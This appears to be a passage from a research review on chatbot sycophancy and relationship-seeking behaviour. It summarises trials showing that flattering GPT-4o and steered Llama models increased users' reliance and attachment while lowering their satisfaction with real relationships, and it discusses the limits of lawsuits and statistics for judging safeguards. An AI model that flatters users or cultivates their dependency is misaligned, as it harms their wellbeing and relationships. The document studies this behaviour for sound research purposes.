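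In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison and followed people for longer. The team included researchers from the *Science* study and the Oxford warmth experiment. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one that took no side, a challenging one, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations where uncritical support could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o.

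People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Researchers usually call a difference of this size, a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20), small. It would put an average person in the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with others, but they became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. That gap narrowed by 0.37 points more than it did in the neutral group (d = 0.19).

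In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had one conversation about a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed it enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that a friend, partner or relative would need more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). If a comforting chat at midnight had the same effect on the woman who feels like a burden, she might be less likely to wake her sister. Rottenberg's mother believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to others. But the experiment covered ordinary dilemmas and measured what people expected, not whether they later talked to anyone.

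Ibrahim and colleagues' work also suggests that the critical chatbot caused part of the effect reported in *Science*. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. The two teams measured somewhat different things, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, making a chatbot neutral rather than sycophantic would probably bring a smaller benefit than the *Science* figures suggest.

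Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone could be susceptible. A classifier or router that acts only when it detects distress would therefore miss most of the people affected, while training the default model to flatter less would reach all of them.

### Attachment and wellbeing

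A chatbot can also encourage attachment without agreeing with the user, for example by joking, confiding in them or claiming to have feelings. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In the study, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

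The researchers controlled the behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote:

adjusted state = original state + λ × steering vector

The parameter λ controls how relationship-seeking the model's behaviour is. At 0 the model behaves normally, at +1 it is as relationship-seeking as the study allowed, and at −1 it is formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

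The table compares people whose model sought a relationship (λ above 0) with those whose model avoided one (λ below 0), in points on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

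Attachment rose, but emotional and social health did not improve. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out any large average benefit or harm within a month.

Some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, one more will show this pattern. For people who also discuss personal matters rather than politics, the estimate is one more in every 11. The first estimate is fairly uncertain because it comes from a one-sided statistical test (p = 0.025), which makes it easier to find an effect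 in the expected direction. The pattern is a classification of survey answers, not a diagnosis.

Reducing this behaviour should therefore lower attachment without making the chatbot less helpful. Attachment was strongest at a moderate dose of +0.5, and the researchers place the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.3, so many developers have room to reduce it. The coldest version had a drawback, however. Of the participants who chose to say goodbye to it at the end of the study, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

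Memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it. This casts some doubt on whether a parent could greatly reduce a teenager's attachment by turning memory off. But the trial included only adults and lasted a month, and memory might matter more to someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year.

### What users prefer

Participants generally preferred the behaviour that harmed them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic model again. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them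 best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

A company that removes sycophancy may therefore lose users to one that doesn't. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release. Letting users choose a chatbot's style won't solve it either if most choose a sycophantic one.

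The commercial penalty for making models less relationship-seeking might shrink with time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than distant ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. A developer that ran an A/B test for a few days would overestimate how much people valued this behaviour over a month. This supports OpenAI's promise after the April update to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

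Developers can't count on users growing tired of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that feelings of connection and understanding declined, and did so faster with relationship-seeking models. The trials used different models and topics, and relationship-seeking is a different behavior from sycophancy. People may tire of a chatbot's jokes and confessions sooner than of being told they are right, which could explain the different results.

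### Looking for effects of real safeguards

All four trials changed a chatbot's voice, instructions or internal calculations for an experiment, and none tested a safeguard that a company had deployed, such as OpenAI's October retraining or its router. If sycophancy makes people less satisfied with their friends, reducing it should help, but the trials can't show how much any particular update helped.

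They were also too small to detect changes in rare crises. Suppose one user in 1,000 would have a psychiatric crisis during a study, and a safeguard halved that risk. Researchers would expect only one or two crises in total in a trial of 2,000 people. They would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has more than enough users for this, but OpenAI would need their consent and a way to learn about crises outside the app.

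Studies of real product changes come closer to a before-and-after comparison, but the available ones measure what people write about a chatbot. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer was using. Ratings rose and fell between versions, and the usual complaints were about content filters, login problems, advertising and worse conversation. Fewer reviews mentioned overuse, dependency or mental health. Ratings are a poor measure of a safeguard because lonely users might rate a chatbot badly if it stopped flirting with them, even if the change protected them.

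Posts about GPT-4o have the same limitation. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined the backlash to its withdrawal and found people mourning a trusted collaborator and the routines they had built around it. People who were relieved or better off without it had less reason to post. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release. The timing fits the suspicion that this model encouraged attachment, but the posts don't show whether it was harming the people who wrote them.

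*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) directly tracked the symptoms of people using a specialised mental health chatbot with automatic safeguards. The study was not a randomised trial, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the recovery that many people make anyway. Its users had also chosen a mental health product rather than a general chatbot. A similar study of ChatGPT users, with a comparison group, would be much more informative than another test of chatbot replies.

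Follow-up is also important for judging crisis lines and alerts. OpenAI says ChatGPT users can now message a local helpline with one click. To tell whether this helps, researchers would need to know how many people press the button, how many reach a counsellor, and how they are a week later. Such figures are hard to find for both this feature and Trusted Contact.

### Why lawsuits and case reports can't show a trend

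A single case can prove that a safeguard failed, and the chat logs may contain evidence of how. Case counts are a much less reliable way to tell whether chatbots are becoming safer, because most cases never become public. Rottenberg's parents discovered her chatbot conversations only because her best friend asked to see her laptop months after her death. They decided not to sue, so a count of lawsuits would leave her out. News coverage can also lead more families to check a phone or call a lawyer, so the number of suits can rise even if the number of deaths doesn't.

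Cases also become public long after the events. Suppose safeguards halved the number of serious cases in October 2025, but families took a year on average to find the logs, hire a lawyer and file suit. Most suits filed in the following year would still concern the earlier period, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the safeguards had failed. Conversely, a model released last month may appear safe only because people have not had time to report cases.

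Much of the evidence concerns models that ChatGPT no longer offers. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported psychological harm, GPT-4o wrote 89.5% of the chatbot messages and GPT-5 wrote the rest. Rottenberg died before GPT-5 or the April 2025 update existed. These cases are good evidence about the dangers of older models, but they can't show whether recent models are safer.

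*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that some users have become pathologically dependent on chatbots or are at risk of it, but describes the mental health crises in the media as isolated cases. Even a complete count of such cases would not show whether chatbots caused them. NPR reports that over half of surveyed US adults have used chatbots like ChatGPT. At that rate, roughly 25,000 of the about 49,000 people who die by suicide in the United States each year would be chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or users of a safer version with users of a riskier one.

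Official suicide statistics take even longer to be published. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted that the latest national figures available in June 2026 were for 2023, the year before OpenAI released GPT-4o. The US suicide rate had risen by about 31% over the previous two decades, mostly before ChatGPT existed. When the figures for 2025 and 2026 are published, a rise or fall could have many causes besides a change in how chatbots reply.
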